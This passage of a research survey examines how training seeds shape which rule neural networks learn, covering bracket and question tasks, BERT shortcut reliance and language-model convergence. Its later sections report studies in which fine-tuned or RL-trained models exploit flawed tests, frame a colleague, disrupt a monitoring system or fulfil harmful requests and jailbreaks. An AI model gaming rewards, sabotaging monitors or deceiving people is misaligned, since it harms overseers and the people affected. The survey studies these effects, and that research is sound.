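and rotating both directions together does not change it. If the model can compute only two products, the best it can do is to keep two of the terms and ignore an axis. It could ignore any axis, including a tilted one, and do equally well. A model that treated all axes alike could only output a constant, because it would have to include all three terms or none.

Chlon and Chlon calculate how much accuracy a model loses if it has to respect the symmetry. Features that the symmetry makes equivalent form a block, like the three axes. Let U be the signal in the best k individual features and I the signal in the best set of whole blocks with at most k features in total. For normally distributed data and labels with noise of variance σ², the extra loss is

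(U − I) / (2σ²)

If each axis carries one unit of signal and k is 2, then U is 2 and I is 0, so the penalty for respecting the symmetry is 1/σ². The penalty is zero when k is 3. Whenever it is above zero, every optimal model breaks the symmetry, and more data or longer training cannot fix this.

The same limit applies to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that compare pieces of its input. Each head compares them using a fixed number of values, called its dimension. Chlon and Chlon trained heads to reproduce a similarity between directions whose features come in blocks of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. The heads treated all directions alike only when their dimension was 1, 4, 9 or another size that whole blocks fill exactly. At other dimensions, rotation changed a head's output by close to the amount the theory predicted.

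The heads in these tests were trained to match the similarity scores directly. In normal use, a head converts its scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. When attention was spread fairly evenly, the tested heads were again symmetric at the predicted size. When it was more concentrated, heads that broke the symmetry did better than any symmetric head made of whole blocks at 16 of the 20 sizes.

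The loss is the same whichever of the equivalent directions a head keeps, so the starting weights and other random draws determine which ones it keeps. Two heads with equal scores could therefore ignore different axes. Larger gradient steps would not help, because every balanced solution has a higher loss. Making the head large enough for the whole block solves the problem.

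## Small transformers that learn a counting rule or a nesting rule

A well-formed string of brackets has as many closing brackets as opening ones, and no bracket closes before it has opened. A network that learns to recognise such strings might check only that the two counts match. In *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) designed a task in which this shortcut always gives the right answer during training. They trained 270 small transformers on it, the type of network used in most language models. A later paper by the same group, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tests whether these models' internal activity on ordinary strings reveals which rule they will follow on unfamiliar ones.

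### Two rules for brackets

Each input is a string of up to 40 brackets, and the model answers true or false. Under the counting rule, the answer is true if the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, called the depth, never falls below zero.

| String | Depth after each bracket | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in |
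|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | Training |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | False | False | Training |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | Out-of-distribution test |

Half the training strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither, so the rules are as perfectly correlated as colour and shape in the yellow-line maze. The test uses 1,000 strings like `())(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are wrongly nested. A model's nesting score is the share of these strings it labels false, which is 0% if it only counts brackets and 100% if it always checks nesting.

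The models had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step. The researchers trained each of the 18 combinations of settings 15 times, pairing each of five seeds for the initial weights with each of three seeds for the order of the examples. Every model made five passes through the same 200,000 strings, so the seeds did not change the content of the training data. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training strings.

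### Counting, nesting and the first bracket

On the test strings, 66 models had a nesting score of exactly 0%. Another 28 scored at least 90%, though only three labelled every string false.

A separate group of 18 models scored about 55% and made nearly identical judgements. They answered "true" if the string began with an opening bracket and "false" otherwise, and about 55% of the test strings begin with a closing bracket. A model that always followed this rule would be right on only 75% of the training data, because the rule gets half of the false strings wrong. These models must have used something better on ordinary strings and relied on the first bracket only for unfamiliar ones.

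The researchers think the first-bracket rule is left over from early training. In their view, the network first learns this crude rule, then learns to suppress it on the kinds of string it trains on, which never include `())(`. All 18 models had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove parts of a network that no longer help. No one-layer model trained with weight decay ended up following the first bracket. Many of the other one-layer models without weight decay also seemed to pass through a first-bracket phase before settling on counting.

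The researchers plot the models by their answers to the test strings, and the three groups appear as clusters. The researchers take this as support for the view that a model either follows a rule or doesn't, with little in between. The scores support that view better for one-layer models than for deeper ones. Of the 180 models with two or three layers, about 130 had nesting scores between 10% and 90%, so most of them did not apply either rule strictly.

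### What depth, weight decay and the seed decide

No one-layer model learned the nesting rule, and all the one-layer models trained with weight decay learned the counting rule. A likely reason is that checking the nesting takes two steps. The model has to work out the depth at each bracket and then check whether any depth is negative, and a one-layer model has no second layer for the second step.

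Two-layer models tended to learn the nesting rule, and all 30 of those trained with the strongest weight decay did so. Three-layer models varied most, with 20 scoring below 10% and 13 scoring at least 90%. Weight decay made runs more alike, but it favoured counting in models with one or three layers and nesting in models with two. If weight decay favours simple rules, then which rule is simpler must depend on the network. The number of attention heads had no detectable effect.

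The seed mattered most when depth and weight decay did not already determine which rule a model learned. Six of the nine combinations of these settings produced some models that learned the nesting rule and some that did not. In the most extreme cases, changing only the initial weights or only the data order switched the outcome almost completely from one rule to the other.

The researchers also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a memory as it goes. None of them learned the counting rule, and all had nesting scores above 60%.

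### Forecasting the rule from attention

The model gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket. At that position, each head's attention weights determine how much each bracket contributes to that head's output.

The researchers looked for heads whose weights separate the brackets at negative depth from the rest. In `()))`, the third and fourth brackets are at negative depth. A head tracks the nesting violations in this string if it gives both of these brackets more weight than either of the first two, or gives both less. The researchers call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contain both kinds of bracket. A model can classify every ordinary string by counting alone, so a hierarchical head suggests that the model computes something it does not need.

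Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule. Among the two- and three-layer models, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled more than half of the test strings false. Lacking a hierarchical head is less informative, because only 68% of the models that labelled most test strings false had one. Earlier theoretical work showed that a transformer can check nesting with heads that attend equally to everything earlier in the string. Such a head averages over the brackets so far, which is enough to tell whether closing brackets outnumber opening ones.

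These percentages describe the same models that the researchers had studied to develop the idea. They also tested forecasts on models they had set aside, using three predictors that had access only to ordinary strings or training settings:

- whether the model has a hierarchical head
- five statistics about its attention, such as the largest weight, which do not refer to nesting
- its depth, number of heads and weight decay

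The table gives each predictor's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Predictor | 120 models set aside at random | All models with one depth and weight decay set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

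When the researchers set models aside at random, the training settings alone gave the best forecast. That test is fairly easy because a third of the models have one layer and never learn nesting.

The right-hand column is more informative about seeds because each test group contains 30 models with the same depth and weight decay, which differ only in their seeds and number of heads. The number of heads has no detectable effect, so predictions based on the settings could hardly do better than chance. Ranking models by the hierarchical head still put a nesting model above a non-nesting one about three times in four. Attention therefore provides information about a particular run that its settings do not, although predictions this accurate would still be wrong about many individual models.

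### Removing heads that predict nesting

A natural explanation is that hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. To test this, the researchers made every head attend equally to all preceding tokens, which removes any tracking of violations, and measured the nesting scores again.

The effect of flattening attention depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to brackets at negative depth. Models with these heads labelled fewer test strings false after the change, as the natural explanation predicts. Sign-matching heads, the more common type, attend to brackets at negative depth only if the string also ends at negative depth, and otherwise attend to the remaining brackets. The presence of sign-matching heads predicts that a model follows the nesting rule, but flattening their attention made models label more test strings false, which means they followed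 the rule more strongly.

The test strings may explain this. They all end at a depth of zero, so a sign-matching head attends to the brackets that break no rule. In `())(`, the head gives little weight to the third bracket, which is the only evidence that the nesting is wrong. The researchers suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

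Flattening one head at a time, which makes it easier to isolate each head's effect, gave the same pattern as changing all the heads at once, but with smaller effects. More seriously, the reversal appears only when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, as in the forecast, removing either type tended to lower the nesting score. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings became violation detectors on the test strings.

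Flattening all the attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.5% on average, but the attention patterns strongly affect some models' answers to unfamiliar strings. A researcher who tried the intervention only on ordinary strings might miss this effect.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about which internal features are useful for prediction in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In their language-model tasks, the most robust predictors were features with a distinctive causal role in the model's behaviour. However, they predicted whether a model's outputs would be correct, while the bracket study predicted which rule a whole model would follow. A side effect of learning a rule could help identify that rule without reliably indicating whether a particular answer is correct.

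### The same forecast for English questions

The researchers repeated the forecast on 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the model has to move "does" to the front. It could learn to move the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does") or the auxiliary of the main clause. In every training question these are the same word. They differ in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first-auxiliary rule wrongly moves "doesn't".

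These models had six layers and about 19 million parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest bracket transformers. They were all trained with the same settings and differed essentially only in their seeds, so the settings could not help with the forecast. All 79 answered every ordinary question correctly.

This time the researchers looked for a head in the first three layers that consistently attends to the main clause's auxiliary as the model begins the question. They found such a head in 59 models and did not find one in 20. About 76% of the models with such a head favoured the main-clause rule on the unfamiliar sentences, and the reported figures imply that about 40% of those without one did. On models set aside for testing, the AUROC was 0.76, close to the 0.73 for bracket models with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay.

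Removing these heads changed the models' preference between the two rules by less than one percentage point on average. The heads again indicated which rule a model followed without being necessary for it, but removing them did not strengthen the rule. The researchers therefore describe the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such a reversal is possible, and do not expect it in general.

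### From a population to a single model

In both tasks, the researchers knew which two rules to look for and could build test examples that separated them. But the models that followed the first bracket had no hierarchical heads, so an observer who expected either nesting or counting would have wrongly concluded that they counted.

The forecasts also required many models, because the researchers first had to fit the attention statistics to 150 models whose rule they already knew. Only by comparing many models could they show that a hierarchical head is a reliable sign of the learned rule for brackets and a weaker one for questions. Training as many large models would be very expensive, which limits the use of such forecasts in audits. The researchers add that random variation and the role of individual heads may both shrink as models grow.

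Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, made a similar forecast for 48 image classifiers. They extracted the part of each network that handles each class, called a circuit, and compared these circuits across picture styles. A network scores well if the circuit for a class stays the same when the style changes and remains distinct from the circuits for other classes. The networks' ranking by this score closely matched their ranking by accuracy on an unfamiliar style, with a correlation of 0.88. But each network had a different combination of architecture, training objective and regularisation, so the result does not show that the score can distinguish between networks trained the same way. The theory behind the score also assumes that a higher score goes with higher accuracy, and Banerjee and colleagues checked this assumption on the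 same networks they were ranking.

Evidence from larger language models is less encouraging. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, 2025) fitted readouts to 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from the models' internal activity. A readout's accuracy did not predict how often the model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Even when a readout was tested on the specific link that mattered, such as that between a subject and its verb, its success matched the model's only 40% to 60% of the time.

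In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Neither of these studies compared seeds, but they suggest that the success with brackets may be hard to repeat in models whose possible rules nobody has listed.

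### Sentences that tip the balance

The question-forming models follow a training procedure from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024). Qin and colleagues studied why some runs learn the main-clause rule and others learn the first-auxiliary rule. They varied the training data and trained models from 50 random seeds on each version.

Half of the training examples are questions, which always fit both rules. In the other half, the model only has to repeat a statement. Repeating a statement doesn't involve moving an auxiliary, so these examples don't favor either question rule, but they still determined which rule most runs learned.

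The result depended on where the repeated sentences had their extra clauses. In a centre-embedded sentence, such as "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table", a clause separates the subject, "keys", from its verb, "are". In a right-branching sentence, any extra clause comes at the end, so the subject and main verb stay close together. The table shows how the mixture affected accuracy on unfamiliar questions, where 100% means the model always moves the main clause's auxiliary and 0% means it always moves the first auxiliary.

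| Right-branching share of the repeated sentences | Result on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|
| 0% | Strong preference for the main-clause rule |
| 1% | Much weaker preference for the main-clause rule |
| 10% | Stable runs end near 0% or near 100% |
| 99% | Runs consistently follow the first-auxiliary rule |
| 100% | About 25%, close to random guessing |

Qin and colleagues attribute the effect to the models' training task, which is to predict each word of a sentence from the words before it, including in the statements they repeat. In a right-branching sentence, the nearest noun is usually enough to predict the verb. Centre embedding makes that unreliable, so the model benefits from representing which words belong to which clause. It can then use this representation to form questions as well.

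They found a similar effect in a task that changes verbs from past to present tense, where a model can make the verb agree with its subject or with the most recent noun. When a clause came between subject and verb (centre embedding), the models consistently made the verb agree with the subject. The models applied this rule to simpler sentences only if the training data contained enough centre embedding. One model can therefore follow different rules for different kinds of sentence, and a test that uses only one kind would miss this.

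### Runs that never settle

With the original question data, every run at some point had learned the training task but followed the first-auxiliary rule on all unfamiliar questions. Many runs then began to use the main-clause rule, but not all of them kept it. In some runs, accuracy on the unfamiliar questions swung widely for the rest of training, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed flat. Some of these swings continued to the end, even though the training steps had become much smaller.

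To measure this, Qin and colleagues tested each model every 2,000 steps and calculated the total variation of its accuracy on the unfamiliar questions:

TV = (1/N) × Σ |Accᵢ − Accᵢ₋₁|

Here Accᵢ is the accuracy at test i and N is the number of tests. Training lasts 300,000 steps, so N is about 150. A run that climbs from 0% to 100% without falling has a total variation of 100/150, or about 0.67 percentage points, however long the climb takes. A run that alternates between 20% and 80% at every test has a total variation of 60 points.

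A run that stayed at 50% throughout would have a total variation of zero, so low variation does not by itself mean that a model has learned a rule. But in the experiments that varied the mixture of sentences, the stable runs all ended at 0% or 100%. The runs that ended in between had kept changing, so their final accuracy partly reflects when training happened to stop. A model saved a few thousand steps earlier might have followed the other rule more often.

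Unstable runs were more common when the data contained a substantial mixture of both kinds of sentence. Qin and colleagues suggest that the sentences favouring each rule compete, so that training settles on one rule with some seeds, on the other rule with others, and never settles with the rest. Their experiments show that the mixture affects stability but do not trace the competition inside the networks. Many of the bracket models did not settle either. Only 53% reached a nesting score of at most 20% or at least 80% and stayed there until the end of training.

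A lack of variety in the data can also stop a model from learning a general rule. Qin and colleagues kept the number of repeated sentences the same but varied the number of grammatical structures in them. With very few structures, training was fairly stable, but the models followed the main-clause rule only for structures similar to those they had seen and answered almost at random for the rest. With a moderate number, many runs became unstable. With a large number, most runs settled on the main-clause rule and applied it to unfamiliar structures.

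## Language models trained or fine-tuned with different seeds

In the bracket and question-forming tasks, two rules fit every training example. Most training data contains no such exact tie, but the seed can still change what a language model learns from it. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports an early example.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT, training each one further to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The seed changed the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. All the other weights, the vast majority, started out identical.

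Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples from the same dataset, MNLI. The copies also made many of the same mistakes. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples. All 100 copies were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on the same 526.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test for shortcuts that a model could learn from MNLI. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. By this rule, "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that always follows the shortcut scores 0% on such pairs, and guessing gives 50%.

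| What the second sentence gets wrong | Lowest copy | Mean | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps subject and object | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Misreads a phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Misreads a relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Splits a pair joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Reads a passive sentence as active | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Across all five types, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. When the shortcut gave the right answer, every copy scored at least 93%, so the better copies were not just answering "implies" less often overall. They used word order to some extent, while the worst copies hardly used it. The passive sentences misled every copy, so copies trained with different seeds can also make the same mistake.

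MNLI does contain pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In one, a man leaves one horse behind and borrows another, and the second sentence swaps the horses' names. All 100 copies got this pair wrong. The correct rule therefore fits MNLI slightly better than the shortcut does, but there are probably too few such pairs to make every run learn the correct rule.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at any of many equally attractive low points of the loss, and that the seed determines which one. A later analysis of the same models fits this picture. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups of copies, one that uses grammar and one that treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words, in separate basins of the loss. A curved path could still connect the basins, like the one that Scimeca and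 colleagues traced between their image classifiers. The copies' behaviour also divides less cleanly than the two groups imply. Even the best copy got about a third of the swapped sentences wrong, so the copies differ in how strongly they rely on the shortcut, and none had fully abandoned it.

### Repeating the pretraining

All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights, and McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the copies would have varied more if each had also been pretrained separately. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) made it possible to check this in *The MultiBERTs*. They pretrained BERT 25 times with different initial weights and data orders, then fine-tuned each pretrained model several times. Each pretraining run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips.

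Two models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run agreed on 93.6% of ordinary MNLI examples, compared with 90.1% for models from different runs. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, the figures were 88.3% and 81.9%. This confirmed the conjecture, and a new pretraining seed made more difference on the unfamiliar sentences than on the familiar ones. Accuracy on the HANS pairs could vary by nearly 20 percentage points depending on the pretraining seed.

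Sellam and colleagues also repeated a test from D'Amour and colleagues that measures how closely a model's handling of "he" and "she" tracks the share of women in each profession. Across the 25 pretraining seeds, the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, a wider range than in the earlier study, although accuracy on the pronoun task stayed at 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points.

This range could come from either stage of training, because the pronoun task needs a separate classifier with its own seed. Sellam and colleagues trained five classifiers for each pretrained model and averaged their correlations. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. If the pretraining seed made no difference, the standard deviation would be only 0.05, the same as for averages of five classifiers picked at random from the whole collection. Most of the variation therefore came from pretraining.

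The pretrained model from seed 1 stood out. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 more classifiers on it and 25 on the model from seed 0. The average correlation was 0.571 for seed 1 and 0.368 for seed 0, and the difference had a p-value of 0.009. They seem to have chosen seed 1 because it already looked unusual, which makes the p-value somewhat too low, but the test compares the two seeds directly.

Changing the training data can shift the average result without making the runs agree. When Sellam and colleagues trained each of the 25 models for another 50,000 steps on text with many of the gendered pronouns swapped, the average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261. It fell for most seeds, but the new values still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. A treated model could therefore show a stronger bias than an untreated model from another seed, and an experimenter who had only those two models might have concluded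 that the treatment increases bias.

Some of the spread between runs can also come from a limited test set, whose examples happen to suit some models better than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points, but the estimate for unlimited test examples was 0.21. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08. The choice of test examples therefore accounted for over 90% of the variance in the smaller model and about 14% in the larger one. This effect matters when differences between seeds are small, but it is unlikely to explain much of the spread on the swapped sentences in HANS, where the standard deviation was 17 points.

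### Larger models become more alike

BERT has about 110 million parameters, far fewer than current language models, and larger models might depend less on their seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It used five of the ten pretraining runs at each size in the *PolyPythias* (2025) collection.

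A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word. Fehlauer and colleagues measured how much two runs disagree using the KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) × log(p(s) / q(s))

Here p and q are the two runs' probabilities for the same position in a text, and the sum covers every possible token s. Suppose one run gives "tea" a probability of 80% and "coffee" 20%, and the other run gives the reverse. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(4) + 0.2 × ln(0.25), or about 0.83. If the right word is "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half, both runs have the same average loss, so comparing their losses would not reveal the disagreement.

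Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over pairs of runs and over 4,662 tokens of text that the models had not trained on, and found four phases.

| Training steps | Disagreement between runs | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Almost nothing, as all tokens are about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | How to use the preceding words |
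| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models | How to use longer contexts |

The loss fell throughout training, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the runs got better at predicting text while growing less alike. They had all learned the same word frequencies, but they began to use context in different ways.

In the last phase, larger models became more alike again, and did so faster, while the smallest models stayed about as far apart as they had been before training. The change coincides with the formation of induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilise training, though the timing alone does not prove it. They also warn that the rising learning rate in the early steps may influence the first phases.

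Even runs of the larger models agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed more on common tokens than on rare ones, where they ended training further apart than they began. An average over ordinary text gives most of its weight to common words, so it can hide disagreement on the rest.

The measure uses ordinary text, which limits what the result implies about learned goals, because the 100 copies of BERT also agreed closely on ordinary examples. The finding that larger models converge would have to extend to cue-conflict tests before it could show that they learn the same rule. Fehlauer and colleagues did find a similar pattern when the models had to choose between a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, but that test also measures prediction of normal English, which all the runs were trained to do. *PolyPythias*, which studies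 the same family of models, similarly concludes that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

A safety test of somewhat larger models gave a less reassuring result. For their main experiments in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to many existing models with up to a billion parameters, then tested them on a large set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests. Models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, while models with different pretraining seeds failed on noticeably different ones, even when their training data was the same. How often a model failed depended much more on the data than on the seed.

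Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run on their own hardware, using its original seed. The new models were hardly more similar to the original, or to each other, than models trained with different seeds were. Tiny rounding differences therefore had almost as much effect as a new seed, unlike in the image generator that Dufour and colleagues retrained.

### Insecure code with two seeds

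Fine-tuning can also unintentionally cause emergent misalignment. A model learns a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code without a warning, and then begins to give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. The training examples fit at least two lessons, "write insecure code" and "be harmful", so the second may resemble a proxy goal. Only tests outside the training task can show whether a model has learned the broader lesson.

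In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned each of 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, with two seeds. Every fine-tuned model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Another language model scored each completion from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. The effect of insecure code is the control's average score minus the insecure-code model's average score.

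| Model | Effect with first seed | Effect with second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) |

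Schreiber and Goldstein call the first two models consistently misaligned because the effect was significant with both seeds. The next three were misaligned with only one seed. According to the paper's text, six models never showed the effect, but its main table lists seven. The detailed results explain the discrepancy. Six models, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, showed no harmful effect with either seed. The seventh, Llama-3.1-8B, showed none with the first seed and has no alignment result for the second. The second run did take place, since the paper reports the model's truthfulness for it.

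The effect was larger with the second seed in all five affected models. If the seed set the order of the examples, all five models would have been trained on them in the same order, and some orders may do more harm than others. But all five differences would go in the same direction by chance one time in 16, so this is only weak evidence.

### Significant with one seed only

The p-values for the three middle models do not show that the seed decided whether they became misaligned. Each p-value comes from a test of whether an effect differs from zero, not whether the two seeds differ from each other. Llama-3.1-70B is the clearest example, because the p-value for its first seed was only 0.001 above the usual threshold of 0.05.

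The published figures allow a rough version of the right test. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, p-values of 0.205 and 0.010 mean that the effects were about 1.27 and 2.58 times their standard errors. The standard errors were therefore about 1.06 and 0.89. The two effects differ by 0.95, and the standard error of that difference is

√(1.06² + 0.89²) ≈ 1.38

The gap is only about 0.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

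For the other two models, the paper gives the second p-value only as below 0.001. If both seeds had the same standard error, the p-value for the difference would be about 0.14 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.07 for Qwen3-30B-Base. So there is no clear evidence that the two runs differ for any of the three models.

The clearest sign of a difference between seeds comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which counts as unaffected. Its two effects have opposite signs and differ by 0.70, or about 2.8 standard errors (p ≈ 0.005). With eleven pairs of runs, at least one difference this large relative to its standard error would appear by chance about 5% of the time. Any real difference could also come from the control, since each effect compares two fine-tuned models and the seed may have changed either one.

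Some of the measurements were very imprecise, so the lack of clear evidence that the seeds differ does not show that they agree. With 720 completions on each side and scores from 0 to 10, the standard error of an effect could not exceed about 0.26. The standard error for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was about 1, so far fewer completions must have counted, probably because Schreiber and Goldstein excluded those classed as code.

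Seeds may also affect when a model becomes misaligned more than whether it does. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model at intervals during its roughly 40 training steps and looked for the last version without a significant effect. For the three models that were misaligned with only one seed, this version came at step 28, 32 or 36. Two runs could follow the same course a few steps apart, and training could end after one had crossed the threshold but just before the other did. Both runs of Qwen3-235B became misaligned, but the last version without a significant effect came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

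The seed that looks safer can depend on the test. Llama-3.1-70B showed a significant loss of alignment only with the second seed. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell with both seeds, but it fell earlier with the first (around step 12, before the model had learned any of the coding task) than with the second (after step 32).

Both consistently misaligned models have over 200 billion parameters, but this may not mean that large models depend less on their seeds. The effects in DeepSeek-V3.1 were also much larger, and a large effect is easier to detect in every run. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is the same size but showed a significant effect only once.

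### The same 7B model at 65% and 39%

In a second set of experiments, two runs differ by more than the noise in the test can easily explain. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes models trained at the UK AI Security Institute by reinforcement learning to solve programming problems. The models received a reward for passing automatic tests, but flaws in the tests let a model pass without solving the problem. Anthropic had reported that models that learn to exploit such flaws, a form of reward hacking, can become misaligned in other ways, and Golechha and colleagues wanted to see if the result held for open models.

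They first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the flaws. After brief instruction training, they ran reinforcement learning with two seeds per model. They then measured misalignment with six tests, including one where the model could frame a colleague and another where it could disrupt a monitoring system. In one variant, caused by a configuration mistake, the prompt during reinforcement learning also described the flaws and asked the model not to exploit them.

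| Model | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 65% and 39% | 4% and 10% | 12.8% and 10.0% |
| Olmo 7B, flaws also in prompt | 44% and 71% | 2% and 3% | 10.1% and 14.8% |
| Olmo 32B | 25% and 15% | 9% and 15% | 6.3% and 5.7% |

The published rates for framing a colleague are all whole percentages, which would fit 100 trials per model. If there were 100 trials, the gap between 65% and 39% is about 3.8 standard errors and the gap between 44% and 71% is about 4, so the two trained 7B models almost certainly behave differently in each case. The 10-point gap for the 32B model is about 1.8 standard errors and could be chance.

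Averaging over the tests hides much of this. The first Olmo 7B run framed a colleague more often than the second but disrupted the monitor less often, so their overall scores were fairly close. In the variant with the longer prompt, the second run framed a colleague more often than the first. The same random draws can lead to a different outcome when the recipe changes, so a seed has no fixed effect.

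The choice of checkpoint may account for part of the gap. Golechha and colleagues generally chose each model's checkpoint by hand, from just after it had learned to exploit the flaws most often. Misalignment also changed during training, so the two runs may have been tested at different points in a similar progression.

For each model, both seeds gave the same result on whether it learned to exploit the flaws at all. When the prompt did not mention the flaws, both runs of each Olmo model learned to exploit them, and neither run of either GPT-OSS model did. Reinforcement learning directly rewards exploiting the flaws, but it never rewards framing a colleague, since no colleague appears in the programming problems. Framing varied much more between seeds.

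Rates of 65% and 39% show that two runs of the same recipe can differ, but it would take many more runs to learn how the rates are distributed. These two results are equally consistent with rates spread evenly between 30% and 75% and with rates clustered near 40% and 65%. Only clustering would suggest that the runs had learned two distinct rules.

### Results from three or more seeds

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with five seeds. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two collections of harmless questions and answers, with all safety-related questions removed, and measured how many of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled. All the groups of fine-tuned models became more harmful than the original, but how much more harmful depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a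 model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

Fraser and colleagues separated this variation from noise in the test. They tested one fine-tuned model five times with some randomness in its answers, and its score changed from test to test. They also tested every model with that randomness switched off, so that only the training seed could cause a difference, and the scores still varied between models. Repeated tests of one model therefore cannot be used to estimate how much another training run would differ.

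With reinforcement learning, even the direction of an effect can change between seeds. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested whether a model's actions depended on its written reasoning. It compared a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, using three seeds for each.

| Reward | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 |
| Faithful reasoning | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 |

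Each of these six effects was statistically significant on its own. A significant result in a single run could therefore look like a property of the reward, although another seed gave a significant result in the opposite direction. The accuracy runs differed by up to 0.18, while the averages for the two rewards were only about 0.06 apart. In the insecure-code experiment, the misleading pattern was the reverse, because a significant and a non-significant result looked like a difference between seeds that the data did not establish.

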